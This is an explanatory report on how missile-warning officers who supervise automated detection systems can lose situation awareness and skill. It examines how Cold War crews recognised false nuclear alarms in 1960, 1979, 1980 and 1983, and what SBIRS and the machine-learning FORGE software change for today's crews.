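# Loss of situation awareness and raw-data reading skill among operators who supervise automated warning systems

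## What does a missile-warning officer assess, and what does "out of the loop" mean?

A missile-warning system uses satellites and radars to detect rocket launches, assesses whether any threaten the country it protects, and reports to that country's leaders. Machines do most of the detecting. The people in the system are there mainly as warning officers, who work shifts in teams called warning crews and judge whether a sensor report shows a real missile attack. They most need to catch false warnings, which are reports of an attack that is not happening, because a leader who believed one might fire nuclear weapons at a country that had fired none.

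Since the 1970s, researchers have reported that supervising an automated system differs from doing the work oneself. Supervisors can lose track of what the system is doing, and over months or years they may lose the ability to do the work themselves. Nearly all of this research concerns pilots, drivers, plant operators and similar operators. How far it applies to missile-warning officers depends on what information they receive and what they do with it.

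### From a satellite to a conference call

The AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), a US Air Force teaching text, describes the Defense Support Program, a family of satellites that began watching for launches in the early 1970s from about 22,000 miles up. The satellites detect the infrared light from a rocket's exhaust. Each one turns once every ten seconds, sweeping more than 6,000 detector cells across the face of the Earth. When a cell passes over a hot source, it produces a signal proportional to the source's intensity, and the satellite digitises the signal and sends it to the ground.

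That stream is raw data, meaning sensor output that software has not yet interpreted. The satellite records each spot only once every ten seconds, and most of its cells respond to a single band of infrared. Still, a person who plotted the readings could check whether the source brightens, moves and burns out like a rocket or stays still like a fire.

At the ground station, computers extract what the primer calls "significant data" about launches and nuclear explosions, which requires some threshold for what counts as significant. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The government released the instruction with redactions in 2018. It describes detection as distinguishing a launch from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. It treats the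 balance between detecting well and reporting anomalies as adjustable, but adds that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated." Lowering the threshold reduces the risk of missing a faint missile but lets more glints through. The station's outgoing messages omit whatever falls below the threshold. Staff at the station could in principle check the original data stream, while staff at a headquarters would have to phone and ask.

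Software next joins the surviving detections into a track, a single object with a launch point and a heading. If two satellites detect the same plume from different angles, the system can place it in three dimensions. The Mission Control Station in Colorado fuses the data into event reports. Analysts then use features such as location and direction to separate threatening launches from harmless ones, a step called discrimination in the instruction. The result is a fused assessment, one machine-made judgment that combines data from several sensors and is shown as an event, a track or a verdict. Most of the raw data disappears at this stage. By the instruction's definition, a notification gives command centres the who, what, when and where of an event. That list omits brightness over time and the detections that the software left out of the track.

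A crew at the ground station evaluates the data and releases the reports, though according to the primer, computers can also generate messages automatically. These officers are the closest to the sensor data. The primer does not describe their screens, so it is unclear whether they judged from intensity readings or finished tracks.

The instruction's rules for theater warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces abroad, count it as a false report when an operator releases a report of an event that did not occur, and as a mission failure when the operator fails to release a report of a real one. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to release a message, such as pressing a button twice, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against accidental release but adds no new evidence about the missile.

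Theater and strategic warning share satellites and a control station but balance speed against error differently. According to the instruction Hayes quotes, theater warning accepts more false reports for the sake of speed, while strategic warning has to be "unambiguous." Hayes doubts that real information is ever that clear and calls the premise "likely often misleading if not delusional." The doubt seems fair, since the same instruction concedes that anomalous reports will continue.

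Reports of a possible attack on North America go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses them. Its staff compare reports from infrared satellites with those from ground radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and England. The military calls this pairing dual phenomenology. It is meant to provide an independent check, which is evidence about the same event that does not pass through the component suspected of error. Radar provides such a check on a satellite, but not on a central computer that handles both feeds, because a fault there could corrupt either or both.

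Even the display of the system's own health is a summary. The instruction rates the coverage of each type of sensor red, yellow or green, and green means that it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area. Up to a quarter of the area may therefore be uncovered, and an officer cannot tell from the colour whether that includes the part that matters at the time.

A person at the warning centre could still telephone the sensor sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, an account of NORAD in the Cold War, describes the command director contacting sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived. A site crew could look at its own equipment and answer by voice, so the answer did not have to go through the central computers. Meanwhile, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference, a call linking the main command posts, and the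 director told the others whether the launch threatened North America.

By this stage, very little of the original detection is left. A White House record at the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents, describes a more serious call, a Threat Assessment Conference. One March 14 during the Cold War, two Soviet missiles rose from the Kurile Islands. Launches from there were not unusual, but the "fan" of one track, apparently the area where the missile might come down, included Alaska. The Pentagon centre convened the conference at 2132 hours, and the airborne command post began rolling in the same minute. The White House official was on the line within a minute. About five minutes later, the duty officers had established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union. The missiles were real, and more tracking could correct the error about where they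 were heading, but a track with no missile behind it is a harder problem.

If the threat had still seemed credible, NORAD would have informed the President. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains that only the President could authorise a launch of the Minuteman missiles.

### How long the crew has

Hayes's summary of the Strategic Command instruction gives no time limit for the crew's judgment. It does include a two-minute threshold for equipment: theater warning units must immediately report any change in their capability that they expect to last longer than that. The instruction also lists ten measures of effectiveness for theater warning, but they are blacked out in the released copy. According to Hayes, they relate to such things as the delay between a sensor's detection and the report.

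Early-warning crews have about three minutes to make a first assessment of whether a Russian missile attack is real, based on a timeline of the American response by Global Zero (2020), an organisation that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. In the timeline, a satellite detects the plume one minute after launch. At four minutes, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report their initial confidence that the attack is real as none, medium or high. The three-minute figure is not official, and later evidence can revise the first report.

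In three minutes, an older satellite sweeping once every ten seconds would get only about eighteen looks at the source. Ground radar would probably not yet detect a missile fired from deep inside Russia, because the missile must first climb above the radar's horizon. The first report would then rest on infrared data alone, and radar, the second kind of sensor that dual phenomenology requires, would contribute data only later.

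### What the officer has to know, and what the machine does

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you while doing a task. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies pilots and other operators, divides it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the first level, a warning officer might notice that a launch report comes from only one satellite when two normally cover the area. At the second, the officer might understand that the system has lost its second viewing angle and may locate the source poorly. The third level is perhaps the most useful in a false warning. An officer who knows when a real missile should cross a certain radar's beam can check the radar at that minute, and an empty screen would be evidence against a real launch.

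Engineers describe the machine's share of the work in a similar way. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a lecture by a psychologist who has worked on automation for decades, sets out a scheme that he devised with Raja Parasuraman and Thomas Sheridan. It has four stages. In a warning system they would look like this:

- Acquisition: satellites scan the Earth, and software filters out signals below the threshold.
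- Analysis: software builds a track, names the missile type and predicts where it will land.
- Recommendation: software proposes what to report, say "high confidence," or advises opening a conference.
- Action: software sends the warning itself.

Within each stage, the machine can do more or less. Wickens's example in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021) is a collision-avoidance display for pilots. At a low level of analysis, it shows all nearby aircraft, and at a high level, it shows only the one most likely to be a threat. At a later stage, it offers the pilot some courses of action or simply orders a climb. Stage and level together determine the degree of automation, which is how much of the whole task the machine does.

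Judging by the 2003 primer and the 2011 instruction, the American system automates almost all of acquisition and much of analysis, and leaves the statement of confidence to people. This is usually considered a moderate degree of automation. Wickens advises designers of safety-critical systems to support diagnosis rather than decision-making, on the grounds that people cope better when that kind of automation is wrong. The advice does not transfer easily to missile warning, because diagnosis is the warning officer's job. A pilot whose display misjudges the traffic still has to fly the plane, and has a window and instruments to help. Software that gives the warning officer a finished diagnosis has done most of the officer's work, even though it sits at an early stage of the scheme and recommends nothing.

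### Which loop?

The phrase "out of the loop" came from aircraft control. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of its earliest uses to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, who described a computer directing aircraft while the controller "could be left out of the loop." The term "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where it means the cycle of sensing a system's state, acting on it, and sensing the result. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel published studies of people removed from such loops in 1979 and 1981. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris formalised the concept in 1995, as did David Kaber and Endsley in 1997.

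"Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" is a later and narrower term. Wickens uses it to describe how poorly a person who has only been supervising the automation responds when it unexpectedly fails. Merat and colleagues do not cover the term in their history, and it remains unclear who coined it. Failure here means any case in which the machine stops, misses something or gives a wrong answer, so a warning computer that runs normally but reports a launch that never happened has failed.

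Merat and colleagues found that the human-factors professionals in their working group disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. They eventually defined a driver's place in it by physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the situation. *Humanwashing* (2026) draws a related distinction between a control loop, in which a person acts on a machine, and an information loop, which keeps a person informed, and treats Endsley and Kiris's work as mainly about the information loop.

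Only the information loop applies to warning officers. They have never controlled the missile, so they cannot take back control when the computer goes wrong. For them, taking over means examining evidence the computer has not processed and reaching their own view. A pilot who takes over can at least control the aircraft, even if badly, but an officer may have no such evidence to examine. This difference is one reason to treat every comparison with pilots and drivers as an inference.

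### Three ways to miss the same error

Wickens has defined out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity in two ways. His 2021 lecture includes failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and "de-skilling," the gradual loss of manual ability through disuse. *Black Swans* includes only the first two, which correspond to Endsley's first two levels. The difference matters because lost awareness and lost skill develop over different lengths of time and call for different remedies.

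Suppose the software reports a launch, but the intensity readings behind the report look wrong for a rocket. One officer misses the error because she has not been following the situation and does not know that a satellite dropped out ten minutes ago or that the report relies on only one sensor. This loss of situation awareness can develop during a single shift, and a good briefing might correct it in seconds.

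Another officer knows all that, has the odd readings in front of him, and goes with the software anyway. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's answer without adequately using other evidence that contradicts it. A person can look at the data and still defer to the machine, although Wickens classes the bias as a loss of awareness because, in his description, people follow the machine without looking at the data behind it. Deferring doesn't require much trust in the machine either. Wickens separates trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is behaviour, and reports that the correlation between them is often low, because people depend on automation they distrust when the workload is high or a supervisor requires it. An officer who has three minutes to answer in a prescribed format may be in that position.

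A third officer is alert and sceptical and calls up the readings, but she cannot tell a rocket plume from a glint of sunlight. She learned to do so in training, and the software has done it for her ever since. Her problem is skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice. Neither better displays nor a warning against trusting the computer would help her much.

None of these describes an officer whose console shows no intensity readings. He may be attentive, independent-minded and well practised, and still have nothing to compare with the machine's answer except another sensor's report or what someone tells him by telephone. Whether that matters depends partly on history, because the case for giving officers raw data relies on the belief that earlier crews caught false warnings by reading sensor returns. The questions are whether they did, and whether an officer who receives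 only the fused assessment, with about three minutes to respond, could still recognise that the machine is wrong.

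## How did Cold War crews discover that a warning was false?

A popular account of one false warning, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, credits people who "reviewed the raw data from the early-warning systems" in June 1980 and found that nobody had launched any missiles. They may have examined infrared readings or radar echoes and judged that no missile had produced them, which would have taken skill. Or they may have only checked whether the satellites and radars were reporting anything at all, which would have taken very little skill.

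Declassified memoranda and a Senate investigation show which of these happened during the American alerts of November 1979 and June 1980. The evidence is much thinner for the radar in Greenland that detected the Moon in 1960 and the Soviet satellite system that misidentified sunlight as missiles in 1983.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

Four American command posts monitored missile warnings at the time. NORAD's was in Colorado, and the one in Nebraska belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and its backup at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. NORAD's computers combined the data from all the sensors and sent the results to the other three posts.

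Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated the alerts, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the infrared satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for missiles fired from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live displays began to show a simulated Soviet attack. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the same false picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the President aboard.

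Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Carter, which a White House military aide forwarded with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they started the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon centre called a Threat Assessment Conference. Officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they had direct lines from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screen detected none.

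According to Brown, the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD stated its confidence that no attack was under way. The two figures may have different start and end points. On either figure, the formal judgement took longer than the three minutes that crews now reportedly have for a first assessment, though the first doubts came within that time.

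Crews also checked warnings by telephone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning center contacted radar sites, which had detected no attack, and that people were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

NORAD was testing software on its new computer system, 427M, when a simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display." The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation of the incident, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, now at the Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

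The false data came from a simulation designed to resemble a Soviet attack, so an officer who looked only at the display had little reason to doubt it. Comparing NORAD's display with the one it fed at the Pentagon would not have helped, since both showed the same attack. To detect the error, officers needed evidence from upstream of NORAD's computer.

It would also have helped the crew to know about the test. Brown told Carter that in future nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without telling everyone concerned, which suggests that nobody had told the crew on duty. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, and its briefers told Senator Hart that the request had been refused for lack of funds. After the false alert, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's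 audit office.

It is less clear how far up the chain of command the false warning went. The best-known version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official, which the Archive quotes. In it, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems were not reporting launches.

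The Archive, UPI (2019) and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) all date these calls to 9 November 1979. That date is somewhat doubtful, because a figure of 2,200 does not match the 1,400 missiles on the screens that day. It does resemble the strings of twos and zeros that a faulty chip produced on 3 June 1980, in an alert that began at 2:26 a.m. Odom monitored the conference call that night. Whichever date is right, crews with direct lines to the sensors had reason to doubt the attack within a few minutes, while Brzezinski was still preparing to recommend retaliation.

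### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending dummy messages. These had the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980, a failing chip in the device that prepared the messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The first false alert, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, 2,020 missiles appeared on SAC's screen and vanished before anyone took action.

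The second lasted about half an hour. In the early morning of 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff replied that they had no sign of a launch. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines anyway. It took this precaution even when the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only a few minutes to escape. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by the northern radars. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

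NORAD's staff could answer SAC's call correctly because their screens received data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD's display, which had been the source of the trouble in November, was a useful check on the others in June. But the staff had no display of what their equipment was transmitting, so they could not see what had alarmed SAC.

Hart and Goldwater summarise what Air Force personnel told investigators about how the command posts recognised the error. They gave three reasons:

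- None of the sensors had detected a missile.
- The displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would be likely to produce.
- Different command posts were seeing significantly different attacks.

Duty officers could see the first reason almost at a glance. Brown explained to Carter that the sensors' own indications appeared on the same boards as the computer output, so the officers could see from the beginning that a false alarm was likely. A fact sheet from the time, held at the National Security Archive, confirms that key sensors with direct connections to SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD showed no hostile missiles. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), likewise records no detections from any sensor and nothing on the direct line from Pave Paws.

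The second reason did take some expertise. Hart and Goldwater describe what a real attack should look like. The satellites would report it first, Pave Paws would pick up any submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and the northern radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive, but on 3 June officers saw 220 of them listed as having landed little more than twelve minutes after the first sign of trouble. Someone who knew the expected order of events would find this absurd, but that requires knowledge of missiles and attacks rather than skill in interpreting infrared readings.

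The third reason applied only because the chip corrupted each post's messages differently. Comparing the messages would not have revealed a fault that sent every post the same wrong number.

It is harder to establish when the crews became confident that there was no attack. Defense Secretary Brown told Carter that the appropriate people had recognised the error within two or three minutes (Brown 1980, in *False Missile Alerts*). Yet the Pentagon did not convene a Missile Display Conference until at least twelve minutes after the first false display, and later upgraded it to a Threat Assessment Conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer ordered the upgrade to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But Brown's earlier memorandum mentions the upgrade straight after the 220 missiles, together with a request for NORAD's assessment, so the upgrade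 reads more like an attempt to find out what was happening. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of the conference, and SAC kept its crews on alert until 33 minutes after the first false display.

Both versions could be partly true. Officers may have suspected an error almost at once and still wanted the NORAD commander's assurance before acting on that suspicion. But Brown was reassuring a president after the fact, and people tend to remember having doubts "from the beginning" more clearly once they turn out to be right.

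The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find it. Engineers had installed software to block another false message, but it failed, and SAC started its engines again. This time, the Pentagon convened a display conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. NORAD's staff now knew about a fault that could produce these symptoms, which probably explains some of the improvement.

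GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June, but this seems to be a mistake. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, describes the incident as contained below that level, and Hart and Goldwater omit that date from their list.

The military then made the cross-check a formal rule. According to Hart and Goldwater, under most conditions SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Officers could already make this comparison, but their earlier instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of attack. The command posts also set up a permanent voice line so that staff at one post could quickly tell the others about a false display.

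### Errors that began in the sensor

In both American alerts, the sensor readings were correct and the error arose later in the warning chain, so crews could expose it by checking what the sensors had detected. In Greenland and the Soviet Union, the false warning began when a sensor detected something real.

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported dozens of approaching Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officials later determined that the "moonrise over Norway" had caused the false alarm. The National Security Archive, citing a classified 1975 history of American warning systems, attributes the report to echoes from the Moon and says people quickly understood that it was false. It does not say who they were, what they looked at or how long they took.

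A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 3,000 kilometres away comes back in about a fiftieth of a second, while one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its equipment may match the Moon's echo to a later pulse and calculate far too short a distance, which is one way the Moon could be mistaken for something much closer. A person looking at the echoes might have noticed that they were odd for a missile, so Thule is probably the American case where reading raw data had the best chance of helping.

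Still, these accounts do not show that the crew identified the Moon as the cause during the alert. Gulf News's wording could describe an investigation afterwards as easily as a discovery at the time. Explaining a false warning can take much longer than rejecting one. In June 1980, officers rejected the attack within minutes, and engineers traced the false warning to a chip days later. The 1960 crew could likewise have decided that there was no attack without any idea that the Moon was involved.

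On 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system that the Soviet Union had recently brought into service falsely reported the launch of several American Minuteman missiles. UPI attributes the error to sunlight glaring off clouds. The satellites' designers had tried to avoid this kind of problem. PBS explains that American satellites looked down at the whole surface of the Earth, while the Soviet ones looked towards its edge, where natural phenomena were less likely to resemble missiles.

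Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to judge the report, later said that he broke protocol and did not pass the alert on, according to IPS. In the most familiar version of the story, he reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, and he did not fully trust such a new system. These are judgments about how an enemy would behave and how reliable the equipment was, and neither depends on raw data.

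Raw data may have come in through the station's visual observers, but accounts conflict on what they could see. An observer who saw no rocket plume had strong evidence against a launch only if the light was good enough for a real plume to show up. In poor light, the observer would have seen nothing either way, and Petrov would have learned almost nothing from the report. Unless the light conditions are known, the case isn't reliable proof that human observation outperformed the machine.

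A second kind of sensor would not have helped much at first, since a missile launched from the American interior would have taken several minutes to rise above the Soviet radars' horizon. SAC's officers in 1980 did not have to wait, because the satellites had detected no launch.

Petrov also had less political reason to dismiss the warning than the Americans had in 1979. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior figures in the military, intelligence services and Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983. Someone who shared that fear would have found an attack easier to believe, though one with so few missiles could still have seemed strange.

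### What did the work

The table separates the evidence that people consulted at the time from the cause that investigators or later writers identified.

| False warning | Cause | Evidence at the time | Time to reject it | Did anyone read raw data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Unclear | "Quickly"; no figure | Possible, but not documented |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live displays | Direct lines from satellites and radars; contact with radar sites | Doubts within 1 minute; formal judgement in 6 to 8 | No sign of it at the command posts |
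| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip in a communications device | Direct lines from sensors; call to NORAD; implausible and conflicting displays | 2 to 3 minutes by Brown's account; SAC alert ended after 33 | No sign of it at the command posts |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | In the familiar version, few missiles and a new system | Minutes | Disputed |

In 1979 and 1980, officers discovered that warnings were false mainly by checking them against data sent directly from the sensors. PBS may have meant only this data by "raw data", but software had already processed it, so the officers were comparing one machine's output with another's. Hart and Goldwater list computers at the sensor sites as part of the system, and they describe officers at the other posts as having "two separate computations and displays" of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD.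 They also explain that the satellite system compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles before it triggered a warning.

They also had nothing to interpret, because the second output was blank. Officers needed to know that the sensors were working, that a real attack would have shown up by then and that the direct line did not pass through NORAD's computer, but not what a rocket plume looks like in infrared. The claim that reading raw data exposed these two false warnings is roughly right only if "reading" means looking at the sensors' own output instead of relying on NORAD's summary, rather than interpreting returns.

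Telephone calls helped when the person at the other end had separate information. SAC's call to NORAD in June 1980 was useful because NORAD's displays did not depend on the faulty chip. A similar call in November 1979 would have reached people who were also seeing the false attack. The calls to radar sites were more useful because staff there could check their own equipment. Those staff might also have looked at raw echoes in 1979, but the available accounts report only that the radars were not detecting an attack.

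Plausibility was a less dependable test. It exposed the chip failure because the random digits did not look like a real attack, but it was of little use against a simulation written to be realistic. It could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack that did not follow the scenario they had learned in training. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry. They praised the controllers for recognising the bad data in June, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came soon after a false alarm.

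Knowing about a fault has the same drawback. It probably helped NORAD on 6 June, and Petrov's reported distrust of the new satellites turned out to be justified. But a crew that has seen the computer report nonexistent missiles twice in a week may be too quick to assume that the next warning is also false. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

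Much depends on where the error begins, as another incident shows. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference. This seems to be the false launch off the Oregon coast described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left before impact.

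A direct line from the Mount Hebo radar would have carried the same error, because the error began at the radar. Satellite data showing no launch would have been better evidence, and a radar operator who could recognise a decaying orbit might also have provided it. The published summaries explain what the object was, but do not describe how the duty officers worked it out. This is frustrating, because skill with raw data would seem to matter most for errors that begin in the sensor.

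### The warnings that nobody recorded

Every warning of a nuclear attack during the Cold War was false, including these. An officer who dismissed them all without looking at any evidence would have been right every time. The incidents can therefore show what evidence people had and how they said they used it, but not whether the same people would have recognised a real attack.

Errors that someone caught are also more likely to appear in the record. If a leader had launched missiles because of a false warning, probably nobody would have survived to write a careful history of it. A crew might also have believed a false report for several minutes, then seen it disappear before they acted. Nobody would have had much reason to record that as a failure of judgement.

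Hart and Goldwater found that computers and communications equipment sometimes transmitted false information, and that NORAD kept no records of this important type of error until June 1980. NORAD spokesmen estimated that it might happen two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the alert of 28 May 1980 until the government declassified Brown's memorandum decades later. False reports continued after the repairs, as GAO told Congress in 1985.

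Most of the surviving accounts come from officials who had to defend the system. Brzezinski summarised Brown as concluding that the system had been "vindicated" in November 1979. In a memorandum on how to answer questions about the June alerts, Brown expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. A few successes could not justify such a broad claim. Hart and Goldwater also denied that the June incidents had brought the country close to nuclear war, but GAO officials testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

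The disagreement is partly about what counts as close to nuclear war. Starting a bomber's engines is still far from launching an attack. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the same errors had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The crews' success in 1979 and 1980 was partly due to luck in what else was happening at the time.

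The record may also omit some cases in which crews read raw data successfully. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, roughly two a week, about detections that might threaten North America. Hart and Goldwater list only four Threat Assessment Conferences for 1979 and 1980. Officers dismissed nearly everything else at a lower level, and the published reports do not describe how. The surviving documents also come mostly from headquarters. If a crew at a satellite ground station or radar site recognised from the returns that a signal was a reflection and decided not to report it, nobody in Colorado or Washington would have had an incident to investigate.

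## What do warning crews see today, and what would machine learning change?

The American crews who work most directly with the satellite data today are at the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. The crews now rely mainly on the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which, like the older satellites, detects the heat of rocket exhaust. Its main satellites each carry one sensor that scans the Earth continuously and another that operators can point at a chosen region.

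### What a crew at Buckley can check

The SBIRS sensors gather "raw, unprocessed data" and transmit it to ground stations, according to a Department of Defense fact sheet. An earlier upgrade, Block 10, brought the raw data from all the warning satellites into one ground system, as Faul explains in *SBIRS Block 10 overcomes hurdles to secure future ops at Buckley*.

But data can enter a building without appearing on anyone's screen. According to Spaceflight Now's description of SBIRS, software at the control station writes a launch report that gives the missile's type, launch point, launch time and heading, and where it will probably land. Operators then review the report and release it. The value of their review depends on what they can compare the report with.

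C4ISRNet's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) describes the squadron that warned American troops in Iraq of an Iranian attack in January 2020. Its commander, Brandon Davenport, said that the satellites only collect infrared photons and that "our mission team interprets those IR collects." Branum (2007) reports that crew chiefs in an early SBIRS course would learn to translate technical data from the satellite into missile warning. Both descriptions suggest that crews do more than report the software's conclusion, but "interpreting" could mean judging a curve of brightness over time or checking a missile type that the software has already filled in.

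The fullest public account of the warning crews' procedure is Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, about Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024. Three tones sound when the system finds something that looks like a missile. An operator checks the trajectory and "what profile it's building out," and a second experienced operator confirms it. Two junior crew members process the data and call out what they see, and two crew chiefs say whether they agree.

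These operators are reading something close to raw data if the "profile" is brightness over time, but they are reading the software's output if it is the shape of the track. Either way, they start from something the software has already picked out as a possible missile. The second operator can catch a mistake by the first, but both are apparently looking at data from the same system, so they are not an independent check on it.

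The 2011 Strategic Command instruction also gave operators some part in detection. As Hayes quotes it, "the sensor system and or operator" could generate a notification. The Missile Warning Center, a step further from the sensors, was responsible for deciding whether reports of shorter-range missiles were real or false, using "all available information." The instruction also required crews to shut off their outgoing messages, if necessary, when a system fault was producing false reports, which meant someone first had to notice the fault. The instruction may no longer be in force, and it is unclear whether "all available information" ever included sensor readings.

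Public sources indicate that crews at Buckley can inspect a track as it develops, and perhaps some of the signal behind it. It is not publicly known whether they can call up the infrared picture from before the software filtered it, or how long that would take. The Space Force declined to tell C4ISRNet how quickly the crew sent its warning in 2020, and it has obvious reasons not to publish pictures of its screens.

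A current public count of how many events crews detect and dismiss each day would be especially useful, but Hayes notes that there is none. Operators who often reject what the software offers them are exercising judgement, but if they approve nearly everything, their review may be little more than a formality, or the software may be very good.

Crews see many real launches. Davenport put the total for 2020 at about 1,000 missiles, and Hayes cites six to twenty in an uneventful shift. Most come from other countries' wars and tests. Crews therefore have a good idea of what a real missile looks like on their screens, but far less experience of convincing false alarms.

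### What FORGE changes

The Space Force is building a new ground system, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), to replace the one that turns satellite data into reports. FORGE has four parts: a computing framework, the software that processes sensor data, a command-and-control system for the satellites, and relay stations that receive their signals. These were originally one programme. According to DefenseScoop, the Space Force split it up after the system's complexity caused development problems, and began a separate effort to provide interim command and control.

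The processing software is the part that matters most to a warning officer. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted it for operational use, the first unit in Space Operations Command to do so. The command says the software is faster, more accurate and "more automated" with the infrared sensors. Space Systems Command, which buys the equipment, describes the delivery as a step towards full capability. SciTec, the developer, planned four more major milestones over the following two years. One milestone since then has added data from an experimental satellite with a wide field of view, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*.

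Missile warning already uses machine learning. In ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Accepts SciTec FORGE Missile Warning System*, Matt McHugh of SciTec describes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says it lets crews detect "more and stealthier threats sooner." He doesn't specify which tasks the models do, which matters because a model that removes noise from an image affects the crew much less than one that decides whether the object is a missile.

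In conventional warning software, engineers write the rules for identifying a missile. They might require a signal to exceed a certain brightness for several looks in a row and to resemble the stored signature of a known missile. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many labelled examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it separates missiles from other things. It then gives each new signal a score.

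A machine-learning system could find faint patterns that no engineer thought to describe, but its wrong answers are harder to question. If a fixed rule mistakes a glint for a missile, an engineer can point to the condition that the glint met. The reasons behind a learned score may be spread over millions of numbers, and an officer with three minutes has little hope of working them out. She could still ignore the score and look at the signal if her console shows it.

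McHugh also says that the software greatly increases the system's sensitivity, but that is only half of the trade-off that the 2011 instruction described. Good machine learning might also reject glints and fires better, though McHugh's claim about sensitivity isn't evidence that this software does.

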